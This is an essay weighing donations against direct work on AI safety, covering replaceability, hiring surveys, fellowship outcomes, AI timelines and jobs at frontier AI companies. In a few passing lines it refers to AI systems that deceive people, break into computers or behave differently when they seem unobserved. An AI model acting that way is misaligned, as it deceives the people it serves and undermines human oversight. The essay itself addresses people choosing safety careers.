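Direct work, a job that itself reduces the risk, tends to do more good than donating when the worker is hard to replace and the field has more money than suitable people. AI safety in 2026 seems to have more money than suitable people, so the choice there depends mostly on how hard the worker is to replace. Donating is better for people who cannot get a suitable job, for some very high earners and for those who fund groups that large donors avoid.

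### The case for earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. MacAskill (2013) makes the best-known early case for it in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who can work as a charity doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away two-thirds. Her donations would pay for two doctors instead of one. She could fund the best charity she knows of, even if it wouldn't hire her, and switch causes if the evidence changed. Someone else would also take the charity job if she didn't, so if Sophie would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, her taking the job would save only one more life a week.

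MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate's donations could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would otherwise have joined. He also guesses that half the good she would have done in that charity job would have happened without her. On these guesses, donating does 40 times as much good as working at the charity (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

The factor of ten disappears if a person can work for the same organisation they would fund, which leaves a factor of four. That factor depends on the supply of suitable people. If many good candidates are waiting, Sophie is easy to replace and her donations can pay for two of them. A shortage of candidates weakens both arguments for donating, and if there are none, nobody will replace her and her donations won't lead to any hires.

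MacAskill also argued that it is often better to earn more in a morally controversial industry, such as oil, than to earn less in a harmless one, partly because someone else would do the job anyway. A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre quotes a Wall Street veteran who replied that the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they had ever made to undo the harm they had caused.

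### What a job really adds

The counterfactual impact of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise:

counterfactual impact = (new worker's output − next candidate's output) + extra good the next candidate then does elsewhere

Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good a year in a research job, and Ben, the next candidate, would do 8. If Ana takes the job and Ben leaves the field, she adds 2 units. If Ben instead fills a job that would have stayed empty and does 6 units of good there, Ana adds 8. But if Cara would have filled that second job and done 5 units, and she leaves the field when Ben takes it, Ana adds only 3.

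In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls this chain of replacements the iteration effect. Ana's impact is large if the chain ends with someone filling an empty job, and small if it ends with a good candidate leaving. Employers can influence how the chain ends. *More sharing of top candidates*, a 2025 memo, urges them to tell other organisations about finalists they liked but didn't hire.

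80,000 Hours at first sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically close to zero because someone else would do the job. It apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It argued that employers often can't find a substitute at the same salary, and that the person they choose may be much better than the next candidate. Even if half of the good a worker does would have happened anyway, the other half may be a lot. The charity also rejected the idea that people can ignore the harm a job does because someone else would otherwise take the job.

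Management costs increase the relative differences in value between candidates. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), each new worker takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. After that cost, three candidates whose work is worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing to the employer. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much. This also explains why an organisation may leave a job empty even when it has plenty of applicants.

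### Comparative advantage

People who share a goal can often achieve more by dividing up roles than by each doing what would be best if they acted alone. A person's comparative advantage is the role in which they help the group most, given what everyone else could do.

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* describes a hypothetical group of 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, in which each direct worker costs $2.

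| Type of person | Good done through direct work | Donation if earning to give |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 units | $4 |
| Dave | 1 unit | $2 |

If 20 of the 30 Carlies earn to give, they raise $80, which pays for the other 40 people to work directly and do 60 units of good. If the 30 Daves earn to give instead, they raise only $60, but this pays for all 30 Carlies to work directly and do 90 units. The Daves should therefore donate, even though each Carlie could give twice as much.

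The best division changes if a rich donor joins the group. If the donor pays everyone's salaries, which total $120, all 60 people can work directly and do 120 units of good. A Dave who kept earning to give would add $2 that the group no longer needed.

Real groups rarely know everyone's abilities this well. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* argues that people tend to think about their skills and forget to ask which skills employers need. The theory works best when two friends are the only candidates for the same two jobs, which is rare. Todd and a colleague, Matt, were once nearly in that position, when each was considering whether to run 80,000 Hours or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so the best division was fairly clear.

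People can also easily compare themselves with the wrong group. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the example of someone whose friends are all better at starting organisations. This person may still be one of the better founders in the wider community, so perhaps they should start one.

### When money grows faster than the workforce

A simple formula shows how the value of work compared with donations depends on a field's funding:

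output = √(money × labour)

An extra worker adds ½ × √(money ÷ labour), and an extra dollar adds ½ × √(labour ÷ money). Dividing the first by the second gives money ÷ labour, so a worker is worth as many dollars as the field spends per worker. If money quadruples and labour stays the same, an extra worker adds twice as much as before and an extra dollar adds half as much, so a worker is worth four times as many dollars.

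Funding per AI safety worker was about $450,000 in 2025 and may reach $1.6 million in 2026. In this model, a person who left the field to earn to give would have to donate that much each year to make up for their absence. If the workforce has grown from 1,100 to 1,400 since the 2025 count, the 2026 figure would be about $1.3 million.

These figures depend on the assumption that money and labour matter equally. If output were instead money^0.75 × labour^0.25, a worker would be worth a third as much, or about $530,000 in 2026. The formula also treats all workers as identical, and it applies to someone who adds to the workforce, not someone who takes a job another good candidate would have filled.

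The result also depends on how easily money can replace people, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The formula sets it at 1. If computing power could do much of the researchers' work and the elasticity were 2, quadrupling the money would only double a worker's value in dollars. If the elasticity were 0.5, that value would rise sixteenfold. High pay should also attract more people over time, and if the workforce quadrupled too, a worker's value would return to its original level.

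### What employers say a hire is worth

Several surveys have asked leaders of organisations connected with effective altruism how much money would make up for losing or not hiring someone. These organisations work on AI safety and other causes. 80,000 Hours reported the first answers in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and repeated the question in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked different questions of 25 people at a meeting of community leaders.

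| Survey | What the money would make up for | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, 23–24 answers (median) | Losing a recent hire for three years | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 2018, 26–27 answers (median) | Losing a recent hire for three years | $450,000 | $3 million |
| 2024, 25 respondents (mean) | Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| 2024, 25 respondents (mean) | Leaving the job empty | $272,000 | $1.45 million |
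| 2024, 25 respondents (mean) | The community not gaining such a person at all | $2 million | $7.3 million |

In the 2018 survey, 18 people were also asked what Open Philanthropy should pay to bring someone new into the community. The median answer was $2.5 million for someone who could get a technical AI safety job at a leading organisation, and $950,000 for someone who could research catastrophic biological risks at Johns Hopkins University.

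Such figures are not absurd. GiveWell had about 25 staff in 2019 and directed around $100 million a year to charities. A researcher who made that money 2% more effective would add $6 million of value in three years, before subtracting salary and management time.

But there are good reasons to distrust the surveys. Most respondents in 2017 and 2018 seem to have thought about the question for only a couple of minutes, and those in 2018 may have remembered the earlier results. Respondents in 2024 had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several found the questions confusing. A tenth of the 2018 answers for senior staff were below about $380,000 and a tenth were above about $20 million, so even a median is of little use to a job seeker.

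Managers may overrate people they chose themselves, or forget that losing someone would free up their own time. They may also undervalue junior staff who will later become managers. The 2017 and 2018 question was about someone the organisation had already recruited and trained. A new applicant is worth less because the employer still has to do both.

A high answer may also mean only that the organisation has plenty of money. If it can easily raise whatever it needs, its leader will demand a huge sum before giving up a good worker, even though the same money might do a lot of good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours concluded in 2019 that leaders do believe their recent hires are very valuable, but advised people not to base career decisions on the exact numbers.

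The question about first and second choices is the most useful for someone deciding whether to take a job, because it accounts for the person who would otherwise be hired. If a hire stays for three years, the 2024 averages come to about $30,000 a year for a junior job and $152,000 for a senior one. On those figures, someone who could give the same organisation more than that each year would help it more by donating. But this leaves out whatever good the second candidate would do elsewhere. If the job would otherwise stay empty, the averages are about $91,000 and $483,000 a year.

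### How the advice changed

80,000 Hours moved away from its early enthusiasm for earning to give within a few years. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a critical blog post, traces the change to a 2015 article in which the charity advised readers to focus on shortages of talent rather than funding. Leaders in the 2018 survey also rated a lack of talent as a greater limit on their organisations than a lack of funding, at 2.8 compared with 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4.

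Many readers took this to mean that the organisations would be keen to hire them. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), the charity 80,000 Hours had to explain why employers who valued staff so highly had hired only 30 to 50 people in a year. It later reported that there were 20 to 40 openings a year and that fewer than one in ten applications succeeded. In 2019 it said that talk of "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that naming the specific skills in short supply was more helpful. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job*, by a contractor about to join its staff, added that most people's best options were outside organisations that identify with effective altruism.

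Money became scarcer after FTX collapsed in November 2022. In the 2024 survey, 11 organisations said that together they could use another $86 million over the following year before the cost-effectiveness of extra spending fell by more than half. Leaders were estimating what their own organisations could spend well, so the figure is probably too high, but it still suggests that donations mattered more than talk of talent shortages had implied.

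By 2026 the advice had shifted back towards direct work, and Coefficient Giving was calling its own staff time the main limit on what it could achieve. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expects a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He says that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the organization often hires nobody in their place, and the money goes unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that funders are also short of applicants, and get no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support.

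A grantmaker who moves $30 million adds less than $30 million of value, because the money would otherwise be granted later. If a year's delay makes each dollar 15% less useful, getting the $30 million out a year earlier adds as much value as a $4.5 million donation, which is still far more than almost anyone could give.

Muehlhauser was recruiting when he wrote this, and several readers disagreed with him. One, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could absorb another $10 million, including METR and MATS. The reader asked why Coefficient Giving needs more people to find places for its money if such groups are short of it. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other funders, some would spend the extra on work below Coefficient Giving's standard, and some are waiting for staff to review them. If he is right, more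 staff would help, but so would donors who can give to those groups without a long investigation.

A rejected applicant complained that organisations keep urging people to apply and then turn them away for lack of some vague "fit". Muehlhauser says his team has hired people straight out of university who did well, but it can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Organisations are therefore short of particular kinds of people, and someone who isn't one of them can't assume that their labour is worth $1.6 million a year.

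### When donating is still better

People who have applied for suitable jobs without success can still donate to fund the kind of work they wanted to do. *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* argues that many opportunities to protect the long-term future should do more good than saving a life for $5,000. That is a good reason to give, even if people who can get direct work would do more good that way.

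The choice is harder for very high earners. A gift of $1 million a year is less than the $1.6 million in the simple model, but twice the average value that leaders in 2024 put on filling a senior vacancy. Someone who can give that much should probably keep earning unless they could do something few others can, such as lead a new organisation. Few people face this choice. One participant in the discussion under *Earn To Give $1M/year or Work Directly?* estimated that fewer than 100 committed effective altruists earn that much, based on a survey in which six people reported it.

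Independent donors can also support work the largest funders won't, and Muehlhauser says money from sources other than Coefficient Giving is still scarcer. Someone who gives $100,000 a year to a group that needs independent funding may achieve much more than the field's average donor.

Legal limits on gifts to political candidates are a stronger argument for donating alongside direct work than for earning to give, because many people doing direct work can afford the maximum gift to one or two candidates.

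Whether a person's work does more than their donations also depends on the cause. In nuclear security, for example, a donor may be able to rehire an experienced specialist who left when the funding ended.

### One person's choice

Suppose Maya is a software engineer who earns $350,000 a year and could donate $100,000 of it. An AI safety group is considering her for a research job. Its manager estimates that, after accounting for salary, hiring her would be worth as much as an extra $400,000 a year in donations, and hiring the next candidate would be worth $300,000. Maya would therefore add $100,000 a year more than the next candidate in that job. If she takes it, there is a 50% chance that the other candidate will find another job in the field and add $200,000 a year there, which adds another $100,000 on average. Taking the job would therefore add $200,000 a year in total, twice what Maya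 could donate.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Situation | Value of taking the job, per year | Value of donating, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| The job would otherwise stay empty | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| The next candidate is worth $380,000 and would leave the field if rejected | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Maya knows a group where each dollar does three times as much good | $200,000 | $300,000 |
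| Maya could donate $500,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |

80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers for most of these figures, including what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. A manager's answers will have the same weaknesses as the surveys. Maya could check them by asking whether the group has recently closed a hiring round without filling every job, which the manager can answer without estimating. Muehlhauser says this happens routinely at Coefficient Giving.

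She also has to get the job. If she has a 10% chance and would stay for three years, her expected gain from applying in the original example is $30,000 (10% × 3 × $100,000). Two weeks of unpaid leave for interviews and a work trial would cost her less than $14,000 in salary, so she should apply and keep donating until she gets an offer.

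## Which work is most needed, and how should someone choose?

AI safety organisations are short of people who can lead, manage or work without supervision, but have far more junior applicants than places. Someone with several years' experience in security, policy or operations is therefore in a strong position. A recent graduate should test their fit through small commitments and keep other options open. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and small surveys, which cover AI much better than biosecurity or nuclear weapons.

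### The main kinds of work

| Work | Example of a task | How it is meant to lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | Check whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved | Developers can find, correct or contain a dangerous system |
| Information security | Protect the files that contain a trained model | Thieves and hostile states can't copy the model and remove its safeguards |
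| Policy and government service | Draft a rule that requires tests before release | Careful companies no longer fall behind careless ones |
| Biosecurity engineering | Design a cheap reusable mask, or screen orders for synthetic DNA | Pathogens become harder to make and spread less easily |
| Nuclear policy | Work out how inspectors could verify a treaty | Governments keep fewer warheads and are less likely to launch by mistake |
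| Founding and running organisations | Hire staff and manage a budget | Specialists spend more time on their own work |
| Grantmaking | Investigate a proposal and recommend an amount | Money reaches better projects sooner |
| Communication | Explain a worrying test result to journalists | Voters and officials ask for precautions |

These kinds of work depend on one another. Safety tests, for example, achieve little unless someone designs them well and the law stops companies from ignoring the results. Biosecurity engineering depends less on other work because a mask that filters the air works against viruses nobody has identified yet, and engineers can measure how well it works. Nuclear policy work depends most on others because only a few governments can act on the advice.

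### Experienced people are scarce, but juniors are not

In late 2025 the training programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so even organisations with money to spare mainly hire people who need little guidance. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the same preference.

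If a laboratory has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, a thirteenth junior would have no supervisor. Hiring a fifth senior researcher would make room for three more juniors. The shortage of senior staff therefore also leaves juniors waiting for positions.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the published evidence, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the whole workforce McAleese counted in 2025. Some people attend more than one fellowship and some fellowships are short, but there probably won't be enough research jobs for everyone who finishes.

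*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles such as director or chief of staff. Just 11 advertisements stated a minimum level of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

A count on a single day exaggerates the imbalance between senior and junior jobs, because hard-to-fill jobs stay listed longer. If an organisation advertised equal numbers of each, but filled the junior jobs in one month and the senior ones in six, the count would include six senior vacancies for every junior one. But it still shows how few jobs a new graduate could have applied for that day.

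80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, is more encouraging. Several said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course can be enough for jobs outside technical research. This is compatible with the MATS interviews, because someone with three years' experience in law or operations can be new to AI safety and still need little supervision.

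AI may make it harder for juniors to find technical work. The people MATS interviewed said that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice bad designs that juniors often accept. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for people who can start new lines of research to rise. MATS has not formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report held up, so these deserve some caution.

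### Which specialists are hardest to find

Żurek says that research managers are especially scarce and that a good manager need not be an outstanding researcher. Some people who hope to do research might therefore achieve more by managing it.

Żurek cites an analysis in which nearly half the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills. Very few programmes train people for this work. The main uncertainty is whether AI systems that can find flaws in software will replace security staff or give them more to do.

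The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. In the MATS interviews, employers said many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't understand how government works, including what different agencies do and how Congress differs from the executive branch. People learn much of this by working in government. Citizenship rules, security clearances, and the need to live in Washington or Brussels further limit who can take these jobs. Żurek is less certain about policy than about any other area, because policy organisations publish little about whom they need.

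Operations vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's standard. Organisations want people with both experience and an understanding of AI risk, and most candidates have only one. A good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers, so leaving that post empty can limit how much research it does.

Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, which comes to $30–60 million each if the field receives $1.8 billion in 2026. She also describes a disagreement about who can do the job. 80,000 Hours treats grantmaking as a later stage of a career, but Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, started there soon after graduate school. Tripling the number of grantmakers would create only 60 to 120 jobs, so although the shortage is serious for the field, grantmaking is a realistic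 plan for very few people.

The evidence on founders is weaker. Coefficient Giving is looking for more of them, but Żurek found no solid data showing a shortage. She suspects that people are put off because founding an organisation is riskier than taking a research job and often brings no more pay or status.

These surveys contain little information about biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Growing funding for biosecurity should create jobs, and MATS added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026. In nuclear policy, government service is probably more secure for a newcomer than a job that depends on donors.

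### What the training programmes achieve

MATS pairs researchers with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, according to a comment in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, it offered places to about 120 of 2,200 applicants, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS's 2026 applications.

BlueDot runs online courses that take 25 to 40 hours and suit people who are still exploring. The Horizon fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields in American government offices and think tanks for up to two years. Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and is adding 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. Pivotal, a smaller research fellowship, estimates its acceptance rate at 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate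 Fellowship?*.

| Programme | Size | Applicants accepted | What it reports about participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 120 offers, summer 2026 | About 5% | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |
| BlueDot | Over 10,000 alumni | 76% for its 2022 alignment course | 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months |
| Horizon | 35 fellows in 2026 | – | All fellows placed, and a large majority stay in policy |
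| Pivotal | 38 places in 2025 | About 3.5% | – |

The results in the last column are less impressive than they look. Horizon's placement rate counts jobs that the fellowship arranges, so the share of fellows who stay in policy afterwards is more informative. BlueDot doesn't say what it counts as an impactful role. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and Horizon. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

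Low response rates can leave wide uncertainty about how many of a program's alumni work in the field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 46% of early alumni replied, and that 78% of those were working on AI alignment or control. The true share among all early alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

Even a perfect survey would not show how many people would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to do this work.

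BlueDot's 2022 alignment course is one of the few courses whose impact has been estimated. *2022 AI alignment course* reports that, two years later, 105 more participants were working on AI safety than at the start, but estimates that the course was responsible for only about 20 of them. The course cost £440 for each of its 342 students, or roughly £7,500 per additional worker. This would be excellent value, but the estimate relies on participants' self-reports.

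In the comments under Thomas-Walters's article, Ryan Kidd of MATS replies that the programme exists mainly to get talented people into the field sooner. About 10% of alumni said MATS brought their publications forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, says the organisation would not exist without MATS. If he is right, MATS's role in creating Apollo may matter more than dozens of ordinary placements.

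Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were just accepted with applicants who just missed out. If the pass mark were 70, for example, a programme could check how many people who scored 68 to 72 were working in AI safety 18 months later. If 60% of those above the mark were, compared with 45% of those below it, the programme probably raised the share by about 15 percentage points. Single cohorts are too small for this, so programmes would have to pool their data.

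Someone who selects participants for another programme objects that this method measures only the borderline cases, though the top three in a class of 15 often matter more than everyone else. Thomas-Walters answers that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right, but the comparison would still be much better than anything the programmes now publish. It would not show whether employers could have hired someone equally good, which only the employers can say.

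### Testing personal fit cheaply

Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do in a kind of work compared with others who might do it. It matters because a good policy adviser may reduce risk more than a mediocre researcher, even if research is more important on average.

Application forms predict fit poorly. In the MATS analysis, they explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who was admitted but not how well they then did. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who reviewed his early judgments of 60 juniors and found he had rated the two strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average".

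A single rejection is weak evidence of poor fit. Doing some of the work is a better test, and it produces something to show employers. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed strongly encouraged applicants to publish their projects and writing.

It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least time and money, and commit more only if the results are good. Leila, for example, has worked for three years at a telecommunications regulator in Brussels and wonders whether to move into AI policy.

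| Stage | Time | What Leila does | She continues if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 hours | Takes an introductory course in the evenings | She wants to keep reading when it ends |
| 2 | 50 hours | Writes two short papers on current rules and asks three specialists to criticise them | At least one specialist finds a paper useful |
| 3 | 80 hours | Applies for four fellowships and four ordinary jobs | She reaches the final round of at least one |
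| 4 | 6 months | Takes a fellowship while on unpaid leave | Her supervisor would hire her |

The first three stages take 160 hours, or four working weeks, and she keeps her salary during them. If stage 2 goes badly, she might try operations or return to her career with a better understanding of AI. She should set her conditions for continuing before she starts, because she could easily lower the standard after months of effort.

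Fellowships differ in how much readiness they require as well as in the kind of work they cover. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* suggests arranging them in a grid, with readiness on one axis and technical, policy or generalist work on the other. This would help Leila, who is experienced in regulation but new to AI and might otherwise apply for fellowships meant for students.

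### Ord on early and late work

The right choice of work also depends on when it will be useful. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues that distant dangers are hard to foresee clearly. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may discover that another approach mattered more, that a different risk was greater, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Other things being equal, work on a specific danger is therefore more useful close to the time the danger arises.

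But some work is more valuable when done early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. Skills learned at 25 are useful for longer than those learned at 45. An hour spent recruiting might bring in 100 hours of other people's work later. Some research must start early because each step depends on the one before, although Ord was least sure about this reason.

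Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended focusing more on direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and more on specific research after that. He still saw a case for some early research, because it can show which risks are real and give the field academic credibility.

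In 2014, AI experts' median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Twelve of those 26 years have passed, and researchers can now study AI systems that already deceive people and break into computers. Specific research on AI involves much less guesswork than it did in 2014, so Ord's argument now supports doing more of it. His argument still supports recruitment and management too, especially where a lack of senior staff limits how many people can do research.

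### Training first or starting now

Career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that help a person achieve more later. Someone who expects transformative AI soon has less time to benefit from career capital.

In a simple model, a person who starts now does one unit of useful work a year, while a person who first trains for three years does two units a year afterward. Only work done before transformative AI arrives counts.

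| Transformative AI arrives in | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 0 |
| 6 years | 6 | 6 |
| 10 years | 10 | 14 |
| 20 years | 20 | 34 |

Training first is better if AI is more than six years away. But the field is also growing, and if it doubles in size while the person trains, logarithmic returns halve the value of later work. With AI ten years away, training first is then worth 7 and starting now is worth 6.5, so training loses almost all its advantage.

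Training before starting direct work makes sense if it turns a junior person into the kind of senior specialist the field lacks. Many people don't have to choose between the two, because a job in government or at a research organisation builds career capital while doing some good. A full-time degree needs a stronger justification than a job that teaches the same things.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He advises people to plan for this whole range instead of a single date. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be their best option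 about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

Someone with shorter timelines should discount such plans much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives 2030 as his median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental tasks. By his estimate, a five-year project started in 2026 would more likely than not finish too late.

### 80,000 Hours' turn to AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It had long ranked AI as a top priority but had also advised readers on many other problems. It reasoned that very capable AI might arrive within a few years, that the stakes were enormous and that few people were working on the problem.

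Some supporters of effective altruism objected that people who might do more good in another cause would lose a source of general advice. Others worried that the charity would lose credibility if its short timelines proved wrong. Its newsletter has over 500,000 subscribers, so a mistake in its advice could affect many careers.

Ord's recent arguments partly support the critics. He thinks people already working on the AI transition may have moved from hedging against its early arrival to betting on it, and that they underrate work that needs five years or more. He asks career advisers to consider the community's whole range of work. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he still argued for a balance.

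A charity can reasonably specialise in AI, especially if its readers can get advice on other causes elsewhere. Pushing all its readers towards jobs where they can have an impact quickly is harder to justify. An experienced security engineer can start at once, but a 19-year-old with no experience would be competing for the few junior jobs available, and might do better to finish a degree and run a student AI safety group.

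### What it can cost the person

Most applications are rejected. Someone who applies to ten programmes that each accept 4% of applicants has about a one-in-three chance of getting into at least one, if the decisions are independent. They aren't, because the same strengths and weaknesses affect each application. Programmes could soften rejections by telling applicants who narrowly missed out how close they came and referring them elsewhere, as Żurek suggests. Most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, which is an additional barrier for people who live elsewhere.

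Income can be unstable even for people who succeed. A MATS fellow in autumn 2026 gets $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals, for ten weeks. Those who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Summer 2026* says about 80% of recent applicants for this extension were accepted. After that they need a job or a grant. Someone on this path may have to secure funding three times in about 15 months, so anyone without family support should probably save several months' expenses before leaving a permanent job.

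Learning only narrow skills is also risky. A person who spends three years on one technique for examining AI models may find that new models have made it obsolete or that an AI agent can apply it faster. Statistics, security engineering, management and knowledge of government will remain useful to more employers and are easier to transfer to biosecurity if a person's view of the risks changes.

The sense of emergency can also wear people out. Kidd describes working in a constant "wartime mentality", and many people in the field believe they have only a few years left to prevent a catastrophe. Ord writes that nobody knows whether this race is a sprint or a marathon. In the simple model above, someone who works 20% harder but burns out after three years does the equivalent of 3.6 years of work at a normal pace, while someone who keeps a normal pace for ten years does 10. Working harder does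 more good only if AI arrives within about three and a half years.

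## Should people worried about AI risk work for AI companies?

A safety job at a leading AI company can be a good choice for someone who needs access to its unreleased models and could afford to quit. A job that mainly makes models more capable is much harder to justify. Employees drew a lot of attention to AI risk in 2026, but it is difficult to find a major decision they clearly changed.

### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

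Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful or more useful. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) classes most jobs at these companies as capabilities work. Even sales, fundraising and design count, because they help the company succeed and so speed up development. The article advises people to avoid such jobs unless they are very confident that the company is a force for good. But alignment research, information security and writing the rules for releasing models can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

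Some work both makes AI safer and speeds up its development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely considered an alignment technique, but it has arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says experts disagree sharply about which research does.

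The charity also thought that work done after a model's main training run, such as fine-tuning, was less likely to accelerate progress than building larger models. That assumption is harder to rely on now. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who used to lead a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, warns that a model's performance in the main run is only a very rough guide to the harm it can do, partly because of the reinforcement learning that follows. Applicants should therefore ask what they would actually work on. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety jobs.

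### The case for joining

Some safety research needs access to a company's own systems. An outside researcher may have to wait for a model's release to study it, but an employee can examine it earlier, with more computing power and help from the people who built it. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are probably among the most valuable anywhere for people who suit them. Employees also learn skills that are useful later, and they can donate some of their pay to other people's safety work, for which Anthropic offers a match.

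Good practice can spread between companies. In 2023 Anthropic created a "responsible scaling policy" for handling the risks of more powerful models, and 80,000 Hours believes it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies within a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this strategy a "race to the top". He argues that the leading company's safety methods eventually reach its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on Zarkesh's letter. But Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, which Zarkesh blames on competitive pressure.

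Employees can also speak about the danger with an authority outsiders lack. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because Hubinger had not resigned, he could say this and keep working on the problem.

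The most ambitious argument is that the company itself makes the world safer, so even ordinary jobs there do good. Suppose a cautious company would run a 10% risk of catastrophe if it built the most advanced AI first, and its rivals would run a 15% risk. If the company has a 40% chance of being first, its existence reduces the risk by 2 percentage points (40% × 5). But its existence also makes everyone hurry, and if that adds more than 2 points of risk, the world would be safer without the company. If the rivals' risk is 12% instead of 15%, the benefit is only 0.8 points.

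Zarkesh thinks Anthropic employees have a motive to get this calculation wrong, because the worse they think of OpenAI, the easier it is to justify Anthropic's speed. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, and he says he did not see how far he had been reasoning towards a convenient answer until after he left. In his view, the company has accelerated the race, and its hostility to rivals and China has made cooperation harder.

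### The case against joining

Most jobs at AI companies bring dangerous AI closer. But an anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours argues that one more person barely matters, since about 6,000 authors attended the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and one newcomer would add only 1/6,000 to that number.

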